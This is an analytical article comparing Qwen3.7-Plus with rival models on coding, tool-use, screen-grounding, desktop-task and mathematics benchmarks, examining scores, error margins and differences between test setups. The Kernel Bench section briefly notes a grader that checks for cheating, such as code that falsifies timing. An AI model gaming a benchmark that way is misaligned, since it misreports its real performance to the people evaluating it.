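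Google's Android Bench also tests models on writing software for Android phones. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records that the benchmark added Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max on July 8. On the same day, Google listed Opus 4.6 among its archived models and moved the benchmark to Harbor, the testing framework from Terminal-Bench's developers. Any older result for Opus 4.6 therefore comes from a different setup and is a poor comparison for Plus.

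### Using tools

MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can find and combine the right tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect a model to outside services such as a calendar or a database. An agent might have to look up a company's address in one service, find the nearest airport in another and check the weather there in a third. The request doesn't name the tools, and some of the available ones don't help with the task.

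Plus scored 73.2%, compared with 75.8% for Opus 4.6 in Alibaba's table. DeepSeek listed Opus 4.6 at 73.8%, which would reduce the gap to 0.6 points. Anthropic had revised its own figure to 75.8% after the benchmark's maker regraded the results. Alibaba graded its Qwen models with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Alibaba Cloud's May notes, so the Plus and Opus scores may have been graded differently. Plus scored 6 points higher than the figure DeepSeek listed for GPT-5.4, but different grading could also account for some of that lead.

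Some tests add a simulated customer. In tau2-bench, a second language model plays the customer, who might have a phone with no internet connection. The agent can look up the customer's account but can't touch the phone, so it has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode and report what happens. The agent must also follow the company's rules, for example by refusing a refund that they don't allow. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, gave Plus 93% on this test. That is a strong result, but it is so close to the maximum that we can't learn much from it about how Plus compares with the best models.

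VITA-Bench uses similar conversations about ordering food, visiting shops and booking travel, and a model grades them. BFCL-V4, from the University of California, Berkeley, tests the more basic skill of calling functions, which means picking the right function and filling in the right values. Version 4 also tests web search and memory. Qwen3.7-Max scored 75.0 on BFCL-V4, which Alibaba Cloud described as close to Opus 4.6.

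### Planning and faster code

Plus's largest gain over its predecessor was on DeepPlanning, a benchmark designed by Alibaba's Qwen team, where Plus scored 62.3%, up from 41.5%. In each task, the agent must plan a trip of several days or fill a shopping cart while satisfying many conditions at once.

A traveler might ask for three days in Xi'an for two people, leaving Shanghai on a Friday. The hotel must have at least four stars, the trip must include the Terracotta Army, and the total budget is 5,000 yuan. The agent starts with only this request and has to use search tools to find trains, room prices, the museum's opening hours and travel times between places.

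The choices affect one another. Suppose the cheapest train arrives on Friday afternoon, too late for the museum. The agent could move the visit to Saturday, but the only suitable hotel near the museum costs more on Saturday night, which would put the trip over budget. It could then book a cheaper hotel in the center and allow an extra hour for the bus, as long as that doesn't clash with dinner. The finished plan must list the time and cost of everything.

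Software checks the plan against the database. It looks for trains that don't exist, visits outside opening hours, overlapping activities, sums that don't add up and wishes the agent ignored. On the strictest measure, one mistake fails the whole plan. An agent that meets each of 20 independent conditions 95% of the time would meet all of them only 36% of the time. If it met each one 98% of the time, it would meet all of them 67% of the time. A jump of 20.8 points can therefore come from a fairly small drop in careless errors.

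The gain is too large to be due to luck, and The Decoder reported that Plus led Alibaba's comparison on long-horizon planning. But Alibaba designed the test and produced the result itself, and it knew exactly which errors the test penalizes. Alibaba Cloud says it trained Qwen3.7-Max on simulated games in which early decisions have consequences more than a thousand steps later. On YC-Bench, where the agent runs a simulated startup for a year, Max earned $2.08 million, twice as much as Qwen3.6-Plus. If Plus had similar training, its planning may well have improved on tasks other than trips and shopping.

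Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.7-Plus, AI Swine Diagnosis Assistant and Model Studio CLI* also lists optimizing GPU kernels among the model's strengths. GPU kernels are the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. In Kernel Bench L3, the agent must write faster versions of 50 pieces of working neural network code. Alibaba allowed up to 500 tool calls per problem and used GPT-5.4 to check for cheating, such as code that falsifies the timing.

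In May, Qwen3.7-Max produced faster code on 96% of the Kernel Bench problems, compared with 98% for Opus 4.6, 80% for Kimi K2.6 and 78% for GLM-5.1. Qwen3.6-Plus did so on 48%, so Qwen3.7-Plus could improve on it greatly and still fall well short of Opus 4.6.

### Why would it lead in the terminal but trail in bug repair?

The two kinds of test call for somewhat different skills. Repairing a bug mostly means reading someone else's code to find the few lines that need to change. A terminal task may involve installing software, recovering damaged files or training a model. Alibaba's results for its own models are consistent with Plus having improved at terminal tasks but not at bug repair. Between Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Plus, the Terminal-Bench score rose by 8.7 points while the SWE-bench Verified score fell by 1.1.

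The 4.9-point lead over Opus 4.6 that Alibaba reported for Plus in June did not hold when both models used the Terminus harness. Alibaba's own August table for Qwen gives Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores in Terminus of 64.0% for Plus and 78.2% for Opus 4.6, which puts Plus 14.2 points behind. Outside testers got lower scores for both models in Terminus but a similar gap of 11 points. In Claude Code, the two models were almost level.

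The corrections in version 2.1 can't easily explain such a reversal, because they hardly changed the order of the other models. A better explanation is that the two scores in the June comparison came from separate tests, and Alibaba's may have had looser limits. In its notes, Qwen doesn't give the time limits for August or say who ran Opus 4.6, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, Plus isn't clearly ahead in any of the version 2.1 results.

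Chance alone could also have produced the June lead. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus* gives error margins for an older Qwen model of 5.25 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.04 points on SWE-bench. The margins depend mostly on the number of tasks, so they should be similar for Qwen3.7-Plus. Its 4.9-point lead on terminal tasks is smaller than the margin for a single score. Its 3.1-point deficit in bug repair is about one and a half times the SWE-bench margin, which makes it stronger evidence of a real difference than the lead.

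The 3.1-point deficit, about 16 problems, is not conclusive evidence, though. Suppose each model had made one attempt at each problem, and Opus 4.6 had solved 50 that Plus failed while Plus had solved 34 that Opus 4.6 failed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. If they had disagreed on fewer problems, splitting them 36 to 20, the chance would be just under one in twenty.

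The test harness probably didn't cause Plus's deficit in bug repair. Qwen3.7-Max reached Opus 4.6's level in Alibaba's own harness, scoring 80.4%, and Alibaba most likely tested Plus the same way. Max also beat Plus by about three points on SWE-bench Pro and by 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so Plus is more likely to be slightly weaker at repairs than to have had an unlucky run.

Plus's terminal lead therefore seems to come from mismatched test conditions, perhaps with some luck. Opus 4.6 appears to be a little better at repairing bugs and clearly better at terminal work in Terminus. Its advantage is also larger on NL2Repo, which requires building a whole library, than on any of the repair tests. Plus may fall further behind as coding jobs get longer, although its DeepPlanning result shows that it can keep track of a long planning task.

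## How good is it at reading screens, images and video?

According to Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.7-Plus is far better than Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at finding the right place to click on a screenshot. It is about level with GPT-5.4 at finishing short desktop tasks. In an outside test of much longer desktop tasks, it completed 2.8%, the lowest score of the seven models tested. It also does well on images, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on medical questions.

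### Finding the place to click

An agent that works through a graphical interface gets a screenshot and has to reply with an action, such as a click 1,412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 88 from the top. To choose that point, it has to find the exact place on the screenshot that an instruction refers to, such as a button. Researchers call this grounding.

ScreenSpot Pro tests only grounding. The model sees one screenshot and one instruction, such as "lock the background layer", and must give the point to click. The answer is correct if the point falls inside a box marked around the target. The task ends there, so the model doesn't have to plan or recover from a mistake.

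The screenshots come from 23 professional programs on three operating systems, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists software for uses including programming, video editing, engineering design and scientific analysis. These programs crowd many small icons onto a large screen. On a 4K screen (3,840 by 2,160 pixels), an icon 32 pixels square takes up about 1/8,000 of the picture.

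The table gives the scores from Alibaba's launch comparison, as Digital Applied copied them. The other two columns cover tests in which the agent must finish a whole task.

| Model | ScreenSpot Pro (%) | AndroidWorld (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.0 | 81.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1 | 70.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | – | 75.0 |
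| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.5 | – | – |

Plus's lead of 10.9 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is large, but it could depend on whether the models were allowed to zoom. Many models shrink a big picture before they process it. If a 4K screenshot is shrunk to half its width and height, a 32-pixel icon becomes 16 pixels wide and may be hard to tell from its neighbors. A harness can avoid this by letting the model pick a region, enlarging it and asking the model to point again.

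Zooming can raise scores substantially. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes training a small, older Qwen model to narrow its view with tools like these. The model's ScreenSpot Pro score rose 11.9 points, from 26.8% to 38.7%. Some of that came from the training, but the full gain is slightly larger than Plus's lead over either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4.

Digital Applied reports that Alibaba used its own harness and turned off Plus's reasoning for this test, but doesn't mention whether any model could zoom or use other tools. Extra reasoning probably didn't create Plus's lead, since the table lists GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 at high reasoning settings. A difference in zooming or image size might have created it, and would also naturally explain why Opus 4.6 scored almost 18 points below the next model.

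### Finishing a task on a desktop or phone

OSWorld has 369 tasks that an agent must complete on a working computer, using programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a paper by XLANG Lab and its collaborators on a harder successor. The tester checks the state of the computer at the end and marks the task as a pass or a fail. OSWorld-Verified is a July 2025 revision in which the developers fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty, according to the project's page, *OSWorld*.

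On OSWorld-Verified, Plus scored 73.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, a difference of about six of the 369 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 2.3 points, so the two models are effectively tied. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one Alibaba compared with Plus, scored 83.5%, according to XLANG Lab.

AndroidWorld tests whether an agent can complete tasks in the apps of an Android phone simulated in software, by tapping, swiping and typing. Plus scored 81.0%, against 70.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Decoder reported that Plus was also well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. However, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the test as saturated for specialized agents on simple tasks within one app, meaning that they already score near the maximum on those tasks.

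### Why 79% on ScreenSpot Pro doesn't mean 79% per step

Small errors compound over the steps of a long task, as they do over the many conditions of a DeepPlanning trip. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to copy a chart from a spreadsheet into a slide, save the slides as a PDF and email the file. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the task, the agent finishes with probability $p^{20}$. That is 82% when $p$ is 0.99, 54% when it is 0.97, 12% when it is 0.90 and less than 1% when it is 0.79.

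Build Fast with AI's *Qwen3.7-Plus Review* (2026) treats the ScreenSpot Pro score as a per-step success rate. For agents with 50-step jobs, it claims that the difference between 70% and 79% separates an agent that reliably completes complex tasks from one that derails by step 8. But an agent with a 79% chance of success at each step would finish a 50-step job about once in 130,000 attempts.

Plus's own results also rule out this interpretation. If it had a 79% chance of success at each of 30 steps, it would complete about one OSWorld task in 1,200. Alibaba reported that it completed almost three quarters of them, which by the same formula would require a success rate of about 99% per step.

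The difference is partly because ScreenSpot Pro concentrates on small targets in crowded professional software, while everyday tasks mostly involve larger buttons and menu items. Many steps also don't involve clicking. In runs on OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab found that clicks made up 27.4% of the agents' actions and terminal commands 24.7%. An agent that can't find the save icon can press a keyboard shortcut instead.

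An agent can also recover from a bad click. If the wrong menu opens, the agent can see it in the next screenshot, close the menu and try again. Suppose it gets each step right 90% of the time on the first attempt and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Its success rate per step is then 99%, and its chance of finishing the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%.

The grounding score can also make an agent look better than it is, because ScreenSpot Pro's instructions tell the model what to look for. In a real task, the agent has to decide that for itself, and it may click accurately on "Save" when it should have chosen "Save As". GPT-5.4 scored 11.6 points below Plus on ScreenSpot Pro but slightly above it on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whole desktop tasks.

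### Images, charts and video

Alibaba also tested Plus on questions about pictures. The scores for BabyVision, RealWorldQA and MMBC come from FindTube's *Qwen 3.7 Plus for Free*, the transcript of a video that goes through Alibaba's table.

| Test | What it asks about | Qwen3.7-Plus (%) | Rivals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | Mathematics problems with diagrams | 90.3 | GPT-5.4: 91.0 |
| RealWorldQA | Photographs of everyday scenes | 86.9 | Opus 4.6: 73.9 |
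| CharXiv | Charts from scientific papers | 85.9 | – |
| MMMU-Pro | College-level questions with images | 79.0 | – |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medical cases with images | 71.0 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: higher |
| BabyVision | Basic visual skills | 64.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 55.9; GPT-5.4: 53.1; Opus 4.6: 12.6 |
| MMBC | Pictures that require outside knowledge | 46.3 | Opus 4.6: 46.3; others: 18 to 28 |

Plus has its clearest lead on BabyVision, where it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8.8 points. The benchmark tests skills that people learn very young, such as following one line through a tangle. The questions need little knowledge, so a model can't make up for weak visual perception by knowing a lot.

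MedXpertQA-MM requires both image reading and specialist reasoning. A model may detect a shadow on a lung scan but fail to identify which disease would cause it in a patient with a particular history. Plus trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test, which is consistent with Plus being better at reading images than at specialist reasoning. On MathVision, the 0.7-point gap between Plus and GPT-5.4 is too small to matter.

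Opus 4.6's 12.6% on BabyVision is hard to interpret. The model tied with Plus on MMBC, so it can understand pictures, but in Alibaba's comparison it did very badly on BabyVision and ScreenSpot Pro, which both depend on fine visual detail. It may be weak at seeing such detail, or the test setup may have given it pictures that were too small.

Alibaba Cloud names Plus as a leader on the video tests MLVU, TVBench, LVBench and VideoMMMU, the last of which tests whether a model can learn from recorded lessons. It also names Plus as a leader on several tests of driving scenes. These claims need some caution, at least as a digest of the company's post presents them, because the digest also names Plus as a leader on MathVision and OSWorld-Verified, where GPT-5.4 scored higher.

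Newer models score higher than Plus on MMMU-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 89% in the outside tests on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro* page, ten points above the score Alibaba reported for Plus. Two Gemini 4 models are within about a point of Astra.

### Fifth or sixteenth on Vision Arena?

Vision Arena is the part of LM Arena that deals with images. A visitor uploads a picture and asks a question about it, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site treats each vote like the result of a chess game and looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the results. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins a vote is

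$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A model rated 20 points higher would win about 53% of the votes, so models several places apart may be nearly equal in quality. The votes also measure what people like, and a visitor may prefer a clear, well-organized answer without noticing that the model misread a number in the chart.

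In June, Alibaba Cloud wrote that Plus "ranks fifth globally on Vision Arena". That number is probably Alibaba's rank among laboratories. In May, Arena reported that the preview of Plus ranked 16th overall and made Alibaba the fifth-ranked laboratory, according to a post reproduced by traeai, a site that summarizes AI news.

Both ranks can be correct because the laboratory ranking counts only each company's best model. If Alibaba's best model was 16th and the company was fifth, the 15 models above it all came from four other companies. Alibaba Cloud probably gave the company's rank as the model's when it made its claim in June. The finished version of Plus could have climbed from 16th to fifth by then, but it would have had to pass 11 models in a few weeks and match the company's rank by coincidence.

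16th place is still a good result from an outside source. But it is for the preview, and people's votes on answers about pictures are weak evidence of how well the model operates a computer.

### Long desktop tasks

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because the original tasks had become too short and narrow to show what agents couldn't do. The new version has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To keep the tasks repeatable, the developers built 31 websites, including a bank, an email service and a team chat.

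In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses for an employee. It starts with a guide to the company's rules and an old-fashioned claims website. It reads the guide to find the right account codes, then looks through email for receipts and tickets and compares them with charges on the bank's site. The form requires personal details that aren't in the instruction, so the agent has to find them in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive while it works and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, played by another language model, before it submits anything.

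Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while its partial score reflects the share it passes. An agent that fills in most of the expense form but picks one wrong account code gets partial credit but doesn't complete the task.

XLANG Lab ran every model itself, with a limit of 500 steps per task. The table shows each model's results when taking one action at a time, except for GPT-5.5, which always groups several actions together.

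| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5 | 49.3 | 259,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | 49.1 | 150,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 37,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 185,900 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 70,800 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 | 63,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | 28,900 |

Plus completed three of the 108 tasks, or 2.8%. Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 completed five each, but a difference of two tasks is too small to rank the three models. The gap between Plus and the top Claude models is too large to be luck. Claude Opus 4.8 did even better when it could group its actions, completing 20.6%.

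XLANG Lab didn't test Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these results don't show how Plus compares with its main American rivals on long tasks. Alibaba later reported a partial score of 30.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. That is 9.1 points above Plus, but Gemini, unlike Plus, could group its actions.

Plus would probably have scored higher on this test with reasoning turned on. The paper says it ran with reasoning off, while the other models had theirs on. Steel.dev and Yutori both list the same run as using reasoning, but the paper comes from the people who ran the test. The token counts also support it, since Plus wrote less than half as much per task as Kimi K2.6.

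How much higher is uncertain. On Steel.dev's list, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6 from medium to maximum reasoning increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. GPT-5.5 completed more than four times as many tasks as Plus while writing only about 8,000 more tokens per task, so writing little doesn't necessarily lead to a low score. On OSWorld-Verified, Plus scored 73.3% with its reasoning off.

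Running out of steps doesn't explain most of Plus's failures either, since it averaged about 174 steps per task and the limit was 500. XLANG Lab found that agents in general could operate the programs and write code well enough, but failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it.

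Alibaba's main selling point for Plus is that it can mix clicks and commands in one job. In the lab's tests, Plus and MiniMax M3 went back and forth most between working through the screen and working through code, and they also had the most runs that earned no credit. The lab ran each task only once per model for this analysis and doesn't claim that the switching caused the failures.

An agent can fail these tasks even with perfect grounding. On a travel website in OSWorld 2.0, an advertisement keeps moving across the page. The agent can locate the close button exactly in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

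Ma and colleagues also ran Plus on OSWorld 2.0 in LongHorizon-Harness, where it could use both clicks and commands. They used Plus to simulate the user and to grade the parts that need a model judge. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both, so scores from the two setups aren't directly comparable.

Later systems do far better on these long tasks. Claude Opus 5 completes 44.3% of them, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives a partial score of 40.0%, almost double Plus's score, for a later model the company built to operate screens. That model scored 81.5% on ScreenSpot Pro, only 2.5 points more than Plus. The two models' OSWorld 2.0 runs probably used different settings, but such a large gain with so little change on ScreenSpot Pro suggests that finding the right place to click wasn't what held Plus back.

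## Does it lag on logic and hard reasoning?

Qwen3.7-Plus lags on the hardest mathematics and science questions. It scores almost as well as Qwen3.7-Max and Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, but about half as well as Max on Apex, a small set of very difficult contest problems. There is much less evidence that it is weak at "pure logic", because the article that made that claim didn't name a logic test.

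### Where the criticism came from

One subheading in The Decoder's launch article is "GUI tasks shine, hard reasoning tests don't". The only hard test the article cites for this is MedXpertQA-MM, which asks medical questions with images. Plus trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on it, but a low score there could also come from poor image reading or missing medical knowledge.

The phrase "pure logic benchmarks" comes from Developments Today's *Alibaba shifts Qwen toward full agent workflows*, a rewrite of The Decoder's article that probably turned a remark about tougher scientific tasks into one about logic. The rewrite also suggests that Plus works better when a screen gives it structure and visual cues than when it solves an abstract problem without them. That could be true, but a test made of medical images can't show it.

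Other coverage named Plus's 34.7% on Humanity's Last Exam as a weak point. This complaint is better founded, since Plus trails both Max and Opus 4.6 by several points on that test. But many of the exam's academic questions require specialist knowledge, so it isn't a test of pure logic either.

Alibaba made fairly cautious claims about the model's reasoning. In an X post reproduced by traeai, it wrote that the model's text performance "approaches Max". A digest of Alibaba Cloud's developer post places Plus only "among the leading Plus-level systems" in mathematics and science, which presumably means mid-priced models and not flagships. The digest mentions GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests but omits Humanity's Last Exam and Apex, where Plus scored much lower.

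### What the tests ask

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results. They cover biology, physics and chemistry, and specialists wrote them to be hard to answer with a quick web search. Each has four answer options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects, from translating ancient inscriptions to advanced mathematics. Specialists contributed over 2,000 questions at the limits of their own knowledge. Most require a short, exact answer, so guessing rarely works.

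The other three tests use contest mathematics. HMMT February 2026 takes its problems from a high school tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. IMOAnswerBench, from Google DeepMind, has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers partly reworded the problems so that a model couldn't rely on having seen the originals. Both tests check only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

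Apex also checks final answers, but it contains only problems that the leading models of 2025 almost never solved. The MathArena project selected these 12 problems from recent contests.

Alibaba tested both Qwen models in the table below. The scores for Max, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro appear in Alibaba Cloud's May post, which usually cites only one rival per test. A rival missing from a row may have scored higher than the one shown. The GPQA score for GPT-5.4 comes from AI Stats, another site that collects results.

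| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus (%) | Qwen3.7-Max (%) | Max's lead (points) | Rivals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.3 | 92.4 | 2.1 | GPT-5.4: 92.8; Opus 4.6: 91.3 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 92.9 | 97.1 | 4.2 | Opus 4.6: 96.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 86.0 | 90.0 | 4.0 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 89.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.7 | 41.4 | 6.7 | Opus 4.6: 40.0 |
| Apex | 22.7 | 44.5 | 21.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 38.3 |

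Plus has the lowest score in every row. It trails Max by anywhere from about 2 points on GPQA Diamond to about 22 on Apex, so Alibaba's description of Plus's text performance as approaching Max fits GPQA Diamond much better than Apex.

### Why a small gap can hide a big difference

When scores are close to 100%, error rates show the difference between models better than gaps in percentage points. On HMMT, Max leads Plus by only 4.2 points, but Plus scored 92.9%, so the largest possible lead was 7.1. Plus got 7.1% of the problems wrong and Max got 2.9% wrong, so Plus made almost two and a half times as many errors. It also made nearly twice as many as Opus 4.6.

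The error rate is often the more useful number for someone who relies on the answers. On 1,000 problems of this difficulty, Plus would make about 71 mistakes and Max about 29, which the user would have to find and fix.

The ratio of errors makes the gap look more certain than it is, though. The tournament's individual rounds have 30 problems in all. If Alibaba used those, Plus missed about two per attempt and Max about one. A slightly different set of problems could easily have shrunk or reversed the gap.

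To compare gaps at different levels of difficulty, we can use odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. If $p$ is a model's score as a fraction, the ratio of Max's odds to Plus's is

$$\frac{p_{\text{Max}}/(1-p_{\text{Max}})}{p_{\text{Plus}}/(1-p_{\text{Plus}})}$$

On HMMT, Max's odds of a correct answer are $0.971/0.029$, or about 33 to 1. Plus's are about 13 to 1, so the ratio between them is 2.6. The ratio is 2.7 on Apex, 1.5 on IMOAnswerBench and 1.3 on both GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

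By this measure, Max's advantage depends less on difficulty than the raw gaps suggest. It is about as large on HMMT, which is easy for both models, as on Apex, which is very hard for both. It is largest in contest mathematics and smaller on the two tests that draw more on specialist knowledge, though one of those, Humanity's Last Exam, also contains a lot of mathematics.

### Which of these gaps are more than luck?

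Humanity's Last Exam provides the strongest evidence of a real lag because it has the most questions, over 2,000. The standard error of Plus's score is therefore only about one point, and its 5.3-point deficit to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance. However, the question sets may not have been identical. Some questions include images, which Max could not accept at the time, so Alibaba must have tested Max on text alone. A developer whose model reads images could have used the full exam.

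On GPQA Diamond, Plus finished about two questions behind Opus 4.6, four behind Max and five behind GPT-5.4. These differences are too small to rank the models, since the standard error is about 2.1 points, as large as Max's lead over Plus. Scores are also already so high that even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

On IMOAnswerBench, Plus missed about 16 more problems than Max and 15 more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The standard error is about 1.7 points for Plus and 1.5 for each of the others, so a 4-point lead suggests a real difference but could still be luck.

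The 21.8-point gap on Apex equals between two and three of its 12 problems. Developers run a set this small many times and average the results, so Max almost certainly does better than Plus on these particular problems. It is less clear that Max would do as well on another dozen. Suppose Max solved three problems that Plus always failed, and the models did equally well on the other nine. If neither model were better in general, three such problems would still all favor the same model one time in four.

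A test on easier contest problems was too small to show whether Plus lags behind Max. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, gave Plus and Max 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high school contest, and each model got 14 right in a single run. If the gap were the same as on HMMT, Max would be expected to solve only about 0.6 more problems than Plus, so a tie is unsurprising. Atlas Cloud warns against treating its results as a general ranking.

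### What outside testers found

Outside results on GPQA Diamond support Alibaba's figure of 90.3% for Plus. Artificial Analysis measured 90.0%. Epoch AI measured 87.9%, according to Enterprise DNA, a site that lists AI models and their test scores. The three scores differ by at most five questions.

Some score lists give Plus only 81.8%, which equals 162 of the 198 questions correct in one run. The most likely explanation is that somebody tested Plus with its reasoning turned off, which the model allows. If so, the 8.5-point difference from Alibaba's score is how much Plus gains from reasoning before it answers. The lower score shouldn't be compared with rivals' scores at high reasoning effort.

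Plus apparently made no progress on this test in two months. AI Stats lists Qwen3.6-Plus at 90.4%, practically the same as its successor. The newer model may still reason better, because both scores may be close to the highest that the test can usefully measure.

In independent testing by Artificial Analysis, Plus scored 9.1% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Physicists based the problems on unpublished work, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The low score doesn't by itself show that Plus lags behind its rivals, because the problems are very hard for other models too.

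Epoch AI also ran Plus on FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The base set, Tiers 1–3, has 295 problems, of which Epoch AI keeps 285 private. Plus scored 34.4% on the private problems, which corresponds to 98 correct answers. A separate Tier 4 has 43 even harder problems.

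In this test, the model can write and run Python programs while solving a problem. Suppose a problem asks for a count that depends on a number n, where n is very large. The model might compute the count for small values of n, guess a formula from the pattern and then look for a reason why it holds. Finally, it submits a short program that returns the answer. An attempt can use up to a million tokens, but the harness forces the model to submit an answer once the attempt reaches 660,000.

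Plus scored higher on FrontierMath (34.4%) than on Apex (22.7%), even though FrontierMath uses research mathematics and Apex uses contest problems. One reason is that MathArena selected the Apex problems because models failed them. Being able to run programs probably also helped Plus on FrontierMath. A problem's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for models, and Plus's "hard reasoning" can't be measured on a single scale.

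Plus's FrontierMath score may not be comparable with older results, because Epoch AI released a revised version on June 12, 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Many scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 predate the revision, so the faulty problems could explain part of any gap between those scores and Plus's. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters for comparisons with GPT-5.4.

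### Tests that use real logic puzzles

A formal logic puzzle provides all the information needed to solve it, so it requires no knowledge of science or mathematics. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara live in a row of three houses, and each owns one of three pets: a cat, a dog or a parrot. Cara lives on the far right, Ana lives to the left of Ben, the cat's owner lives in the middle, and Ana doesn't own the parrot. Ana must be on the left and Ben in the middle, so Ben has the cat, Ana has the dog and Cara has the parrot.

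Adding houses and features makes these puzzles much harder. A puzzle with $n$ houses and $m$ features, such as name, pet and job, has $(n!)^m$ possible arrangements before the solver uses any clues. The example has 36. With six houses and six features, there are about $10^{17}$, so a solver has to combine the clues instead of trying every arrangement.

ZebraLogic has 1,000 computer-generated puzzles of this kind, at different levels of complexity. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* lists results for eight models, but Plus isn't one of them. Two older Qwen models scored 97.3%, the highest on the list, and 95.0%. These results make a general weakness at logic puzzles in the Qwen family unlikely, though they don't prove that Plus is good at them. They also suggest that ZebraLogic is now too easy to separate leading models.

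*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) is a harder option, with 300 puzzles drawn from a database of 62,231. Pencil puzzles are grid puzzles, such as sudoku, in which the solver fills in squares according to fixed rules. Waugh's software can check every step as well as the finished grid, so it can show where a model first goes wrong. Each of the 51 models tried the puzzles both by giving a complete answer straight away and as an agent that could check its work over many turns. Waugh published the results in March 2026, three months before Plus came out. Testing Plus both ways would show whether it struggles with logic itself or fails to notice its own mistakes.

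The closest outside result for Plus comes from Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026). The model receives a description of a game position in words and symbols and has to submit the right move. Any move that isn't in the answer key counts as wrong, whether or not it is legal. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers can't train their models for it.

Plus scored 17% on this test, according to Enterprise DNA. The low score is consistent with weak reasoning in an unusual setting, but by itself it doesn't show whether Plus does worse than its rivals. A model may also do badly at a game because it knows little about good play, even if it can work through the rules. Because the game is secret, outsiders can't judge how much of the result comes from weak reasoning and how much from not knowing the game.

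### Following instructions and working in other languages

Plus doesn't lag on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A prompt might ask for a product description in which every sentence has a different number of words. Software can check the result without a model judge. The content can be simple, but the model has to keep track of the condition while it writes.

Score lists show Plus at 79.1% on IFBench, the same score Alibaba Cloud reported for Max in May. The models may have tied, or somebody may have copied Max's score into the wrong row. An outside score of 78.0% for Plus suggests the listed number is about right either way. Alibaba Cloud reported 77.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so all three models are very close.

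Plus also seems to do well on general knowledge. ApX, a site that ranks models, gives it 88.5% on MMLU-Pro, third among the models it lists for that test. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions on subjects from law to engineering, each with up to ten options. They are easier than the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so a model can do well on MMLU-Pro and still do badly on that exam.

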